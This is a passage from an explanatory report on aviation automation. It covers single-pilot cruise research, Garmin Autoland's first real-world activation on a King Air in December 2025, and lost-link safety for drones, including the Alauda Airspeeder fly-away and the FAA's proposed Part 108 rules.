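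An airline could instead require the woken pilot to wait before acting. Niedermeier and Buch tried a 15-minute wait in the A350 simulator. In a scenario with a seriously ill passenger, five of the nine resting pilots broke the rule by operating equipment or joining in decisions too early. The researchers had taken the resting pilots to a briefing room or coffee bar instead of letting them sleep, so the trial did not test how well a groggy pilot would perform. It does suggest that a safety case should not count on pilots to sit and watch during an emergency.

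### Errors, workload and security

The same scenario tested how pilots made decisions alone. As the passenger's condition worsened, bad weather closed Lisbon, the most obvious airport for a diversion. One pilot, flying alone, chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and the crew corrected the choice after the other pilot returned. In another crew, the returning captain made the same mistake at first. Two pilots can still miss a fact, but having both in the cockpit gives each a chance to catch the other's error.

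Zon and Roelen found no adequate substitute for this cross-checking. Software could check predictable tasks, such as a calculation or a step in a procedure, but not every judgement. A lone pilot can check their own work, but may miss a mistake because of the same misunderstanding that caused it. The danger is greatest for actions that nobody can undo, such as shutting down the wrong engine after a fire.

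Workload was usually manageable. In the medical scenario, the median lone pilot rated mental demand at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and pilots who called their colleague early had an easier time. When two hydraulic systems failed, workload rose sharply for some pilots but not for others. The lone pilot must decide whether to ask for help, and captains in the A320 experiment hesitated to wake their colleague even after recognising that the rules required it. Pilots also typically need a toilet break after a little more than two hours, which is less than the planned time alone.

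If the rest area is outside the cockpit, a hijacker or violent passenger could stop the resting pilot from returning. The lone pilot could also be the threat. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately crashed an Airbus A320. If an operator on the ground replaced the second pilot, the aircraft would depend on a radio link that could fail or be attacked. False satellite navigation signals are also a risk, because a lone pilot has nobody else to notice that the displayed position is wrong.

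### What "not demonstrated" means

For each situation, the researchers identified what the second pilot contributes and looked for a replacement. They often could not judge the replacement because manufacturers had not given them details of the systems under development. EASA's conclusion is based on the current cockpit, so it does not rule out a future design.

The evidence for a shortfall is stronger for some hazards than for others. It is known that existing detectors are slower and less reliable than a colleague, and that no available system can cross-check every decision. The effect of sleep inertia on a real crew is mostly unknown. Even if all nine crews in the A350 simulator had performed perfectly, the true failure rate in similar cases could still have been as high as 28 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

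The NLR study did not show that single-pilot cruise would be less safe overall than current operations, because it did not estimate the total risk. EASA's test applies to the overall level of safety, so better automation or better-rested pilots could in principle make up for slower detection of an incapacitated pilot. But those who want to change the rules must show that the risks are equal. Nobody has, so EASA can refuse without proving that single-pilot cruise would cause more accidents.

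### Bainbridge's ironies

A lone pilot could be incapacitated at any moment, so Roelen and van Droogenbroeck concluded that the aircraft would need to be able to fly itself, including choosing an airport and landing there. Some small aircraft can already land automatically after their pilot stops responding. If an airliner could do all this, its pilot would mainly monitor the automation and make decisions in situations its designers had not foreseen.

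The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are badly suited to this role in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew mainly on industrial process control. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to do the rest and monitor the machine. But people need practice to keep their skills, and they understand the current state of a process best when they are controlling it, so automation weakens both their skills and their understanding. People are also poor at watching for rare events, and Bainbridge cited research suggesting that their attention declines after about half an hour. When the automation fails, they must take over in an unusual situation that demands more skill than normal operation.

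More reliable automation makes this worse because it gives pilots fewer chances to practise. They may therefore recover from a smaller share of the remaining failures, even if those failures are no harder than before. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck raise similar concerns about fading manual skills and sudden jumps in workload after long periods of monitoring.

The automation that replaces the second pilot could also make the remaining pilot less able to recover when the automation fails. Bainbridge's argument does not show how large this effect would be, and regular simulator training could reduce it. The argument also applies to today's crews, who already spend much of the cruise watching the autopilot, so it is not enough on its own to show whether two pilots are safer than one.

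### Manufacturers, unions and the smart cockpit

Manufacturers argue that automation already does enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, and that new equipment and procedures can cover the remaining risks. Airbus's plans include handling pilot incapacitation, simplifying the cockpit and giving pilots more help with system failures. Fewer pilots per long-haul flight could save airlines money, although Zon and Roelen expected no savings unless regulators changed the limits on working hours.

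Pilot unions want two pilots to remain in the cockpit. In a medical paper that the US pilots' union ALPA hosts on its website, Simons and Maher (2025) object that current medical standards assume a second pilot and that sensors cannot reliably replace one. They add that research on today's long-haul crews is a poor guide to boredom and sleep in single-pilot cruise. Unions have jobs at stake, but these objections closely match the gaps in the NLR reports. The objections are not fully independent of those reports, since Simons also worked on the study.

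EASA responded in 2025 with a plan to concentrate on bringing advanced equipment into cockpits that still have two pilots. In the longer term, this "smart cockpit" would reduce workload, monitor pilots' alertness, detect incapacitation and protect against security threats. EASA will consider new ways of operating, including smaller crews, only if data from normal two-pilot flights show that the equipment improves safety. It has given no date for that decision.

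Flights with two pilots would quickly show how often a detector raises false alarms, because the other pilot could check each one. Measuring how many real emergencies it misses would take much longer. At 0.45 cases per million flight hours, a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have between one and two medical incapacitations annually. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one in 100 would take about 300 cases without a miss, or more than 200 years of flying by that fleet. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from simulated incapacitations, and engineers would need to show that the detector responds to real ones in the same way.

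## Garmin Autoland and the King Air landing of December 2025

Garmin, a US maker of aircraft electronics, sells a system called Emergency Autoland that lands a small aircraft after its pilot stops responding. This reverses the arrangement on the 737 MAX, where Boeing relied on pilots to recover when software failed. The FAA first certified Emergency Autoland in May 2020, and by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft carried it, from piston aircraft to twin-engine jets (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

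In *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, Daleo (2026) counted only one recorded activation of Autoland outside tests and demonstrations. It happened on 20 December 2025, on a flight from Aspen, Colorado, and both pilots were conscious. Autoland has apparently never landed an aircraft whose pilot was incapacitated.

### The accidents behind it

In 1999 a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew for nearly four hours with nobody answering the radio, then crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, says that accident directly inspired Autoland. In 2023 a Cessna Citation similarly flew over Washington, D.C., without responding and crashed, killing four. The NTSB (2025) concluded that a shared cause, such as a loss of cabin pressure, had probably incapacitated everyone on board.

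Autoland needs no oxygen, so it can keep working after a common-cause failure of this kind has disabled everyone in the cabin. It still depends on working Garmin electronics, fuel and flight controls that move freely, and a fault in any of these could prevent both Autoland and the pilot from landing safely.

### From activation to engine shutdown

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) describes how the system is activated. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a marked button. It can also start automatically in several ways. If the pilot has not touched the controls or displays for a long time, a message appears, and Autoland can start if nobody responds. If the aircraft has been flying erratically, the autopilot levels the wings, and Autoland takes over if the autopilot stays in that mode for long enough. If the cabin loses pressure, the autopilot begins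 an emergency descent, normally turning left and going down to 15,000 feet, where there is more oxygen. Autoland then starts unless somebody has switched off the descent.

Autoland waits up to ten seconds after a button press, or two minutes after an automatic activation, so that people on board can cancel a mistaken activation. It then sets the transponder, which identifies the aircraft on radar, to the emergency code and broadcasts a mayday. For the next 25 seconds it usually flies straight and level to give controllers time to move other aircraft.

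Meanwhile, Autoland ranks airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the range of the remaining fuel if that is less. The ranking accounts for runway length and width, wind, weather and terrain. Autoland selects only airports with a published satellite-navigation approach, favors those with a control tower, and usually avoids the busiest. If the weather at the selected airport gets too bad, it selects another.

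A synthetic voice then announces the airport, the runway and the time to landing. It repeats the message on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz, and switches to the airport's frequency when the aircraft is close. The aircraft descends to the start of the final approach, circling if it arrives too high. Autoland lowers the flaps and landing gear, raises the nose just before touchdown, steers along the centre of the runway and brakes to a stop. On many aircraft it also shuts down the engines. Autoland leaves the aircraft on the runway and broadcasts that the runway is blocked.

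Autoland does not act on instructions from air traffic controllers, as Franklin (2021) explained for EASA in *Emergency Autoland*. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it also cannot detect other aircraft, or people and equipment on the runway. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns. It will not abandon a landing even if the runway is blocked, and versions with older software may choose a closed runway.

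Accounts conflict on whether Autoland follows the collision-avoidance system's instructions to climb or descend. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), describes it as able to do so. The FAA and the Civil Aviation Authority state that it does not, and they are probably more reliable because they approved or reviewed the system. A safe landing therefore depends on people outside the aircraft clearing other traffic from the airspace and runway.

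A pilot who recovers, or who was never ill, can take back control at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button. Garmin expected the people at the front to be passengers, and designed a touchscreen that keeps their hands away from that button.

### The flight from Aspen

The aircraft was a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop built in 1984 and fitted with Autoland in February 2025. It left Aspen at 1.43 pm with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) printed a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, describing what followed. The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent and Autoland engaged automatically, and the pilots left them on.

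Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Niles reported in *Autoland Crew 'Consciously' Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)* that the pilots were already going there, which would have made the choice easy. Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes on the tower's frequency, although the aircraft was only two miles from the airport. The aircraft flew a wide circle to the southeast before lining up with the runway.

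One of the King Air's pilots did try to explain the situation by radio. A pilot flying nearby told AIN that he had heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of cabin pressure. The Air Current describes a recording in which one of the King Air's pilots said they could talk only on that frequency. Someone else replied that the crew would have to cancel Autoland to change frequencies.

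The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio. He cleared it to land on any runway, in case the pilots could hear him, and told another pilot that the airport was closed. The King Air landed at 2.19 pm and stopped on the runway. Neither pilot needed medical treatment. The next day the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, low enough that its pilots did not need a pressurised cabin.

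King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reported that Garmin confirmed the landing and called it the first start-to-finish use of Autoland in an actual emergency. This wording does not rule out earlier partial uses, and IFATCA describes one. In September 2024, an unidentified object struck a Cirrus jet approaching Austin, Texas, and Autoland activated twice, for ten seconds each time, before the pilot landed.

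The FAA told The Air Current that it was investigating the King Air flight. The NTSB was gathering information to decide whether to investigate, according to a report by the news site AvBrief in the forum thread *La prima volta dell'Autoland*. Neither agency appears to have published any findings. The explanation of why the pilots left Autoland on comes from their employer, which had an interest in defending them. The radio recordings support its claim that at least one pilot was conscious, but they cannot show how the pilots made their decision.

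### A false announcement

Autoland announced that the pilot was incapacitated because nobody had cancelled it. None of its sensors measured the pilots' health. The two pilots were conscious, wanted the system to continue, and did nothing to stop the descent or the activation that followed. Autoland would have received the same input if they had been unconscious.

The pilots could have corrected this only by switching Autoland off, which would also have ended the automatic landing they wanted. They therefore had no way to show the system that they were conscious without taking control. A separate button to confirm that the crew was alert would have provided one. Garmin's system already accepts such a confirmation after long inactivity, when the pilot can dismiss the message with a key press.

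Autoland could not announce the landing without reporting incapacitation. The Civil Aviation Authority lists the system's scripted messages, and the one that gives the landing details always includes the words "pilot incapacitation", whether a frightened passenger pressed the button or the cabin lost pressure.

There is a good argument for having Autoland assume the worst, because wrongly taking over from a healthy pilot closes an airport for a while and calls out rescue crews unnecessarily, while failing to take over from an unconscious one may kill everyone on board. People short of oxygen often don't notice that their thinking is impaired, so a pilot who confirms being well may be wrong. Autoland could still miss an incapacitated pilot who is confused but keeps pressing buttons, much as the detectors proposed for airliners can miss subtle incapacitation.

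That argument supports taking control, but it does not require a false announcement. Autoland could broadcast what its sensors have recorded, such as a loss of cabin pressure and no response from the pilots. Controllers would probably still have cleared the runway, but they would have had more reason to try to reach the crew on the emergency frequency. The Civil Aviation Authority instead tells controllers to assume a medical emergency. IFATCA also points out that many controllers are not required to listen to the emergency frequency and some cannot.

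The mistaken claim that the pilot had been incapacitated spread quickly. Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* reported it as fact, and AVweb, which published the article, later corrected it in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. Four months after the flight, IFATCA's paper still cited an early report of the landing as evidence that such systems had saved lives.

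### Should the crew have taken over?

Buffalo River Aviation said the pilots left Autoland on because the aircraft was in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and they could not keep some of the system's functions while switching off the rest. The company said the pilots monitored the landing and were ready to take over.

In *He Says, She Says*, the flight instructors Joe and Deanna Casey disagree about the decision. Joe Casey has run thousands of training exercises on sudden pressure loss, and finds that the pilots who cope best take the controls first and use the automation afterwards. He suspects this crew would have landed safely without Autoland, so he does not credit it with saving their lives. He worries that praising the flight will teach pilots to press buttons when they should be flying.

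Deanna Casey thinks the pilots' decision not to take over was one of several correct options, though she would probably have taken over herself. She teaches that the emergency is largely over once the pilots have their masks on. Taking over would have let them choose the runway and explain the situation to controllers. But she objects to people judging in comfort a decision the pilots had to make amid noise and stress.

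The rules do not settle the dispute, because a lawful decision may not be the safest one available. The King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, but US regulations let a pilot in command depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires. The company relied on that authority.

The weakest part of the company's case is its claim that the pilots were supervising. According to The Air Current, the manual describes the system only in outline and does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing. The publication could not establish whether any operator had developed formal training for pilots who stay conscious. If a vehicle had driven onto the runway, the crew would have had to see it and disconnect Autoland in time, possibly without knowing that Autoland would otherwise continue the landing. In the FAA's terms, the crew were using Autoland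 as supervised automation, although Garmin had designed it to work without supervision.

The pilots could also have kept Autoland on until they were clear of the mountains and then taken over. They would have had its help in the hardest part of the flight and restored normal radio contact before landing. It is unclear whether the weather allowed this. The Air Current expects that if the aircraft had crashed under Autoland's control, the pilots would have been blamed for using it, whether or not they had the information to supervise it.

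### Why emergency use needs less proof

Airliners have landed themselves in fog for decades, using systems that must meet much stricter standards than Garmin Autoland. These systems have two or three autopilots, radio altimeters and navigation receivers, and need specially equipped airports. Under EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration*, manufacturers estimate landing performance through statistical simulation and check the simulation against flight tests. Angle of Attack's *AIM DECODED* reproduces FAA guidance that pilots must still stay alert during these landings and be ready to disconnect the system.

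Garmin persuaded the FAA and EASA to relax some of these standards. Phil Straub, who heads its aviation division, told The Air Current that losing the crew is already a "post-catastrophic" event. Autoland should therefore be compared with an aircraft that nobody is flying, which will probably crash. Requiring the airliner standard of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would have made Autoland too expensive for most small aircraft, leaving their passengers with no protection.

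The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a lone pilot is incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft always crashes when this happens without Autoland. The table shows how often accidents would happen if Autoland were used only when the pilot was incapacitated, and how often if it landed the aircraft at the end of every one-hour flight.

| Autoland landings that end in an accident | Accidents when used only for an incapacitated pilot | Accidents when used on every flight |
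|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 10 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 100 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion hours | 1 in 1,000 hours |

A system that crashed on one landing in ten would prevent 90 percent of deaths from pilot incapacitation, but it would be too dangerous for routine use. Autoland's real failure rate should be far lower, since Garmin tested it extensively in flight and analysed how it could fail. But Garmin has not published a rate, and Straub declined to say which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

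The comparison must also include people who were not already in danger. An uncontrolled aircraft may crash in open country, whereas Autoland flies it towards an airport without detecting other traffic. Needless activations can also endanger people who were otherwise safe. Joe Casey roughly estimates that aircraft with Autoland had flown 250,000 hours by the end of 2025, with one complete activation. If conscious crews left Autoland in control at that rate and one landing in 100 failed, there would be an accident every 25 million hours, four times as often as in the table's second row, where the pilots really are incapacitated. Autoland would still prevent many more accidents than it caused, but most of the remaining accidents would involve pilots who could have landed the aircraft themselves.

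A single event cannot establish such a rate, but the calculation shows why the approval depends on how people use the system as well as on how well it lands. When the crew is conscious, Autoland should be compared with their own chance of landing safely, which is normally very high. Healthy pilots may come to use it more often. The Air Current compares Autoland with the whole-aircraft parachute in Cirrus light aircraft. Some pilots who used the parachute were also criticized for not landing by hand. Its use has since become normal, and Cirrus now credits it with saving 270 lives.

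### What the landing shows about pilotless flight

From the start, some analysts saw Autoland as a route to pilotless aircraft. One of them, Richard Aboulafia, told Aerospace America that it "could be a back door to standard automated flying". The King Air landing shows that the whole sequence can work in an old aircraft after a real equipment failure, outside a planned demonstration.

The King Air landing shows little about how often the Autoland sequence would work. One success in one attempt establishes, with 95 percent confidence, only that the success rate is at least 5 percent. Garmin's test landings are much better evidence of how precisely Autoland can land, but Garmin's engineers planned those tests.

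The flight also had a human fallback, which a pilotless aircraft would lack. Two pilots had flown the take-off and climb, and according to the operator they remained ready to take over throughout the rest of the flight. Controllers kept other aircraft away and closed the airport, which they could not do for every arrival. An aircraft that flew itself every day would have to avoid traffic, follow controllers' instructions and abandon a landing when the runway was blocked.

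Reliable Robotics, a US company, is developing an autopilot for everyday use in the Cessna Caravan, a small cargo and passenger aircraft. It is designing the system to meet the full safety requirements for small aeroplanes and the existing standards for automatic landing. The company still plans to have a pilot in command, and expects that pilot to supervise the flight from the ground when the cockpit is eventually empty.

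## Uncrewed aircraft that lose contact with their pilot

A pilot who supervises a flight from the ground, as Reliable Robotics plans, can help only while the radio link works. If the link fails, the aircraft must fly itself until contact returns or the flight ends. Every remotely piloted aircraft therefore needs an automatic response to a lost link, and its safety case cannot rely on a human during that response, even though the aircraft is not legally classed as autonomous.

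### When the law calls a flight autonomous

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) defines an autonomous aircraft as an uncrewed one that does not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. EU Regulation 2019/947, which the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU, applies nearly the same test to the operation instead of the aircraft. An operation is autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene while the aircraft is operating. *Aviation Autonomy* (2024), a consultation paper from the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, presents this definition alongside that of a remote pilot, who either works the controls or, when the aircraft flies automatically, monitors its course and can change it at any time.

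Under the official guidance, an aircraft that follows a pre-programmed emergency procedure, such as an automatic return to its take-off point, is not carrying out an autonomous operation. Without this exception, these definitions, read literally, would make any drone autonomous from the moment its link failed. A flight could then change its legal category whenever a building blocked the signal, and the pilot's responsibility would end when the link dropped and resume when it returned.

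The exception makes sense for assigning responsibility, because the pilot or operator chose the emergency procedure before take-off, but it doesn't help in judging whether the procedure is safe. A drone flying home without a link to its pilot needs the same safety evidence as one designed never to have a pilot, at least for the few minutes and manoeuvres involved.

The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation regulators, has a scale of automation. Its highest level covers functions in which a person cannot intervene in real time, either because the designers excluded intervention or because practical limits prevent it. The Law Commission found the scale clear but hard to turn into legislation, because it grades separate functions while the law has to classify a whole operation.

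### From a lost signal to the ground

The aircraft first has to detect that the link has gone. It normally receives regular signals from the ground, and if none arrives for a set time, the flight computer treats the link as lost. A very short limit would end many flights early without good reason, because brief dropouts are common, for instance when the aircraft banks and its body shields the antenna. But with a long limit, the aircraft keeps following old commands. At 20 metres per second, an aircraft with a ten-second limit travels 200 metres before it reacts.

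The aircraft then usually waits while the pilot moves to a better position or tries a second transmitter. A multirotor drone can hover, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle. Larger aircraft can set their transponder to 7400, the code for a lost link, so that controllers know nobody can relay their instructions to the aircraft.

If contact does not return, the aircraft follows a route the operator loaded before the flight, often back to the take-off point. The route has to avoid obstacles and crowds and be short enough to complete on the remaining battery or fuel, even if the wind has changed. Air traffic controllers also need to know the route in advance, because they cannot redirect the aircraft and have to predict where it will go.

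A preset return requires the aircraft to determine its position, so it can be unavailable even when the radio link works. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) described a DJI Matrice 600 drone that had a compass error and reverted to manual flight. Its pilot commanded a return home, but the drone did not respond. By the time he realised this, it was out of sight, and it drifted until it hit the roof of a house.

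The procedure ends with a landing at a chosen site or, if the aircraft cannot reach one, with flight termination, which is deliberately ending the flight by stopping the motors or releasing a parachute. Rockets carry more violent systems for the same purpose. Termination usually sacrifices the aircraft to limit where it can come down. An aircraft without such a system flies until its energy runs out. In May 2020 operators in Latvia lost control of a 25-kilogram experimental aircraft with enough fuel to fly for 90 hours at about 70 kilometres per hour, or some 6,300 kilometres. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport, and searchers found the aircraft in a tree 13 days after it took off.

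### How SORA credits containment

European regulators assess most of these risks with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method that JARUS developed for drone flights risky enough to need permission but not full aircraft certification. The operator rates the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the two ratings together give a level from I to VI. That level determines how strong the evidence must be for 24 safety objectives. For example, the objective of having an adequate radio link is optional at level I, needs low robustness at levels II and III, and high robustness at levels V and VI.

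These ratings mostly concern the area where the drone is supposed to fly. A flight over an empty field may score well even if a stadium is next to it, so SORA has a separate step for what happens if the drone leaves its planned area. EASA's *AMC & GM to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2023), which adapts version 2.0 of the method, sets two standards for keeping the drone inside.

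Basic containment requires that no probable failure of the drone or of any outside system it relies on takes the drone beyond its operational volume, the airspace approved for the flight. A failure is "probable" if it is likely to happen at least once in the system's life.

Enhanced containment applies where an escape would be worse, such as next to a crowd or to the busiest class of airspace. It also applies in populated areas if the operator has counted keeping people out of the way as reducing the risk. The chance of the drone leaving its operational volume must be less than 1 in 10,000 per flight hour. No single failure may take it beyond the ground risk buffer, a strip around that volume in which a falling drone should land. Developers must follow a recognised standard for any software or electronics whose errors could directly send it past the buffer.

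A termination system receives credit for helping to meet these requirements. Suppose a drone's autopilot would send it out of the approved volume once in 1,000 flight hours. A termination system that stops nine in ten of these escapes before the boundary reduces the rate to one in 10,000, just short of the enhanced containment requirement. The calculation is the same as the one for pilots' recoveries in the opening section, except that a machine makes the recoveries. It is valid only if the termination system does not fail for the same reason as the autopilot, which the single-failure rule tests.

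The target is far looser than the one in a billion that regulators require for catastrophic failures of airliners, because a drone that leaves its area will usually hit nobody. Even so, a fleet that flew a million hours a year and only just met the target would have about 100 escapes annually.

Stopping the motors does not protect anyone directly beneath the aircraft. SORA therefore gives separate credit for equipment that makes the impact less harmful, such as parachutes. An operator who wants both kinds of credit has to show both effects.

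The evidence required also depends on the level. At levels I and II, a national authority may accept the operator's declaration that a drone up to three metres across meets EASA's method for enhanced containment. At level IV, EASA should verify the design, and at levels V and VI the drone should have a type certificate, the approval that a conventional aircraft design needs. JARUS has since issued version 2.5 of SORA, which grades containment as low, medium or high. The Civil Aviation Authority introduced a UK version of SORA in April 2025.

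### The kill switch at Goodwood

On 4 July 2019 the Australian company Alauda demonstrated an uncrewed electric aircraft at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The Airspeeder Mk II weighed 95 kilograms and was a three-quarter-scale version of a racing aircraft that would carry a pilot. About 200 guests watched, most from a roof terrace, and 35,000 people were at a festival about a mile away. The AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) reconstructed the flight from video because the aircraft carried no data recorder.

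About 65 seconds after take-off, the aircraft levelled itself without a command. The pilot realised he had lost control and told the colleague beside him, who tried the kill switch, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet, entering airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then its battery ran down and it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, without hurting anyone.

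The aircraft had behaved as designed. When its link failed, it held the last throttle setting and levelled itself, so that the pilot would have a stable aircraft if contact returned. It had been climbing, so it kept climbing. It had no satellite navigation and could not fly home by itself, which left the kill switch as the only protection.

That switch had its own battery and radio frequency, but it was not fully independent of the flight controls, because the airborne electronics of both systems were in the same box and were exposed to the same vibration and impacts. The box came from a second aircraft that had lost power and landed hard the day before, and the team had not inspected it in detail. Investigators found hobby-grade components, burnt insulation and a kill switch built on a prototyping board, where one loose wire could disable it. A relay and a power lead were detached from the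 board after the crash, and the switch worked once the investigators reattached them.

They could not determine whether those parts had come loose before the impact or because of it, or why the main link failed. Radio interference and a fault in the onboard controls were the most likely explanations for the link failure. A shared cause is therefore possible but unproven.

Alauda had wired the relay so that the flight controls stayed powered if the kill switch died. This protected the aircraft from a needless crash, but the switch could fail in flight without anyone knowing, because it sent no signal back to the ground. The crew had tested it successfully before take-off. If it failed after that, losing the link was enough for the aircraft to fly away. If Alauda had wired the relay the other way, a dead switch would have cut the power at once and dropped the aircraft onto ground that was meant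 to be clear of people.

Even if the switch had worked, people would have had to react very quickly. The pilot had to notice the failure and tell his colleague, who then had to type a command into a laptop. The Civil Aviation Authority had checked Alauda's estimate of how far the aircraft would travel as it fell, but the estimate did not include any reaction time. The AAIB calculated how much time there would be if the aircraft was at the edge of its display area, 20 metres up and heading for the guests. The last row extends the AAIB's method to the highest speed the aircraft reached.

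| Speed | Distance covered while falling | Time to act before it could land beyond the safety buffer | Time to act before it could reach the guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m/s, the permitted limit | 22 m | 2.1 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 16.7 m/s, the display speed in Alauda's safety case | 34 m | 0.7 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 25 m/s, the highest speed flown | 50 m | None | 1 second |

EASA's guidance for drone operators, which did not yet apply, assumes a reaction time of two seconds. Alauda's written procedure was slower because it required the pilot to announce the loss of signal, then try to regain it while spotters moved people away, before calling for the kill switch. The AAIB thought it would have been safer to trigger the switch automatically as soon as the link failed.

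That advice suits a cleared display area. Over a town, a drone that stopped its motors at every lost signal would be more dangerous than one that waited a few seconds and flew home. The right response to a lost link depends on what is below the drone, so the operational design domain has to include that response.

### What Alauda's safety case left out

The safety case listed 22 hazards and rated 16 of them catastrophic. One was radio link failure, which could cause uncontrolled flight over populated areas. Alauda judged it improbable, citing a survey of radio signals, powerful transmitters with a backup, and the kill switch. It did not consider what would happen if the kill switch failed too.

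Each of these safeguards was weaker than the document suggested. The team surveyed the signal for the flight controls but not for the kill switch, and did so with the electronics outside the aircraft's aluminium frame, which might block the signal. The transmitter used a frequency that UK rules did not allow for airborne use, and ran at a hundredth of the power used on earlier flights in Australia. The backup transmitter was in the workshop. The document said every spotter would have a kill switch, but there was only one.

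Some statements were untrue. One passage gave an automatic return home as the remedy for a fly-away, although the aircraft had no such function. Another described the finished aircraft as having passed an airworthiness assessment by Australia's aviation regulator. The regulator told the investigators that it had made no specific assessment.

The Civil Aviation Authority's reviewers told Alauda in June that the flight posed a high risk to the public and that critical recovery systems seemed to be missing. They asked the Australian regulator for information, learned that it needed Alauda's consent to share any, and decided to rely on what Alauda had told them. Their main protection was to limit the aircraft's height and speed so that it would crash within a safe area if someone used the kill switch. They approved the flight on 3 July without meeting the team or inspecting the aircraft.

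That protection depended on the kill switch working. The area limits, the speed limit and the lost-link procedure all relied on a single relay and a few wires, although they looked like separate layers of defence. A reviewer could have found this by asking what each layer needed to work.

The AAIB made 15 recommendations, including that the authority examine unfamiliar aircraft and watch a test flight before approving them, set minimum standards for onboard safety systems, and require radio surveys where those systems depend on a radio link. Inspection matters for SORA as well, because a declaration from a team like Alauda's would have given little assurance. Alauda had one permanent employee besides its chief executive, and the AAIB found little sign that the company understood the relevant engineering standards.

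### Supervision instead of piloting: Part 108

At Goodwood one pilot flew one aircraft that he could see. Delivery companies want a few people to oversee many drones far beyond their sight, and US rules have allowed this only through individual approvals. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, known as Part 108. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the rule would cover flights up to 400 feet above the ground by aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) with their load, which is more than six times the weight of the Airspeeder. Operators would need a permit or a certificate, depending on the operation.

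Under the proposal, automation would fly the aircraft, with no manual steering. A flight coordinator would monitor the flight and could intervene through simple commands, such as hold or land. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the organisation's flights as a whole. Neither would need a pilot's licence.

The safety case therefore cannot count a coordinator who is unable to fly the aircraft by hand as a fallback for a failed autopilot, because any command to land still needs the autopilot to carry it out. The coordinator can help when the automation lacks information, for example about a fire on the route or a helicopter on its way to an accident. A lost link removes that help, but the aircraft should still be able to fly. In this respect the design is more robust than Alauda's, in which the pilot flew the aircraft and a lost link meant a loss of control.

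Avoiding other aircraft is harder. Pilots have traditionally done this by looking out of the window, and a drone has nobody aboard to look. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the proposal would sometimes make crewed aircraft that do not electronically broadcast their position give way to drones, though not around airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Where drones had priority, the safety argument would depend on the crewed aircraft's pilot, who may have great difficulty seeing a small drone in time. In January 2026 the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* reopened the consultation on right of way and on the broadcasting equipment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication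 and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

On 3 December 2026 the final rule was still under White House review, which had begun on 10 July. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December, and an executive order had asked for the rule by February. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributed the delay partly to a government shutdown. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the transport department, said the department had taken longer to avoid tying the rule to technology that would soon be outdated. He expected the final version to be very close to the proposal.

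### Pilotless aircraft for passengers and cargo

Part 108 would not cover larger aircraft built to carry passengers or substantial cargo, which must be certified. The FAA accepted Reliable Robotics' certification plan in 2023, and the company flew a Cessna Caravan with nobody on board that November. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing an electric air taxi that carries four passengers and no pilot, and first flew the full-size aircraft in December 2025. The FAA had not certified either company's system by the end of 2025. An accepted plan sets out the requirements the maker must meet and how it will show that it meets them, so most of the evidence comes later.

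Both companies intend to have people on the ground who can intervene. Under the European and UK definitions, their aircraft would therefore be remotely piloted, however little those people did on a normal flight.

International rules are also being written for that kind of aircraft first. New ICAO standards for the airworthiness and operation of remotely piloted aircraft, including the command link, collision avoidance and emergency procedures, were due to apply from 26 November 2026. Until now the UK has had no technical standards for certifying uncrewed aircraft. Applicants have been referred to whichever requirements for conventional aircraft are "applicable", which the law does not specify. The Law Commission's final report, *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), expects the new standards to close much of this gap, but does not expect flights in the medium term without a pilot able to intervene.

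### Who holds the pilot's duties

Aviation law gives the pilot in command many duties, from checking that the luggage is secure to avoiding collisions. The UK government asked the Law Commission what should happen to these duties when software performs them, and who should be liable when it goes wrong.

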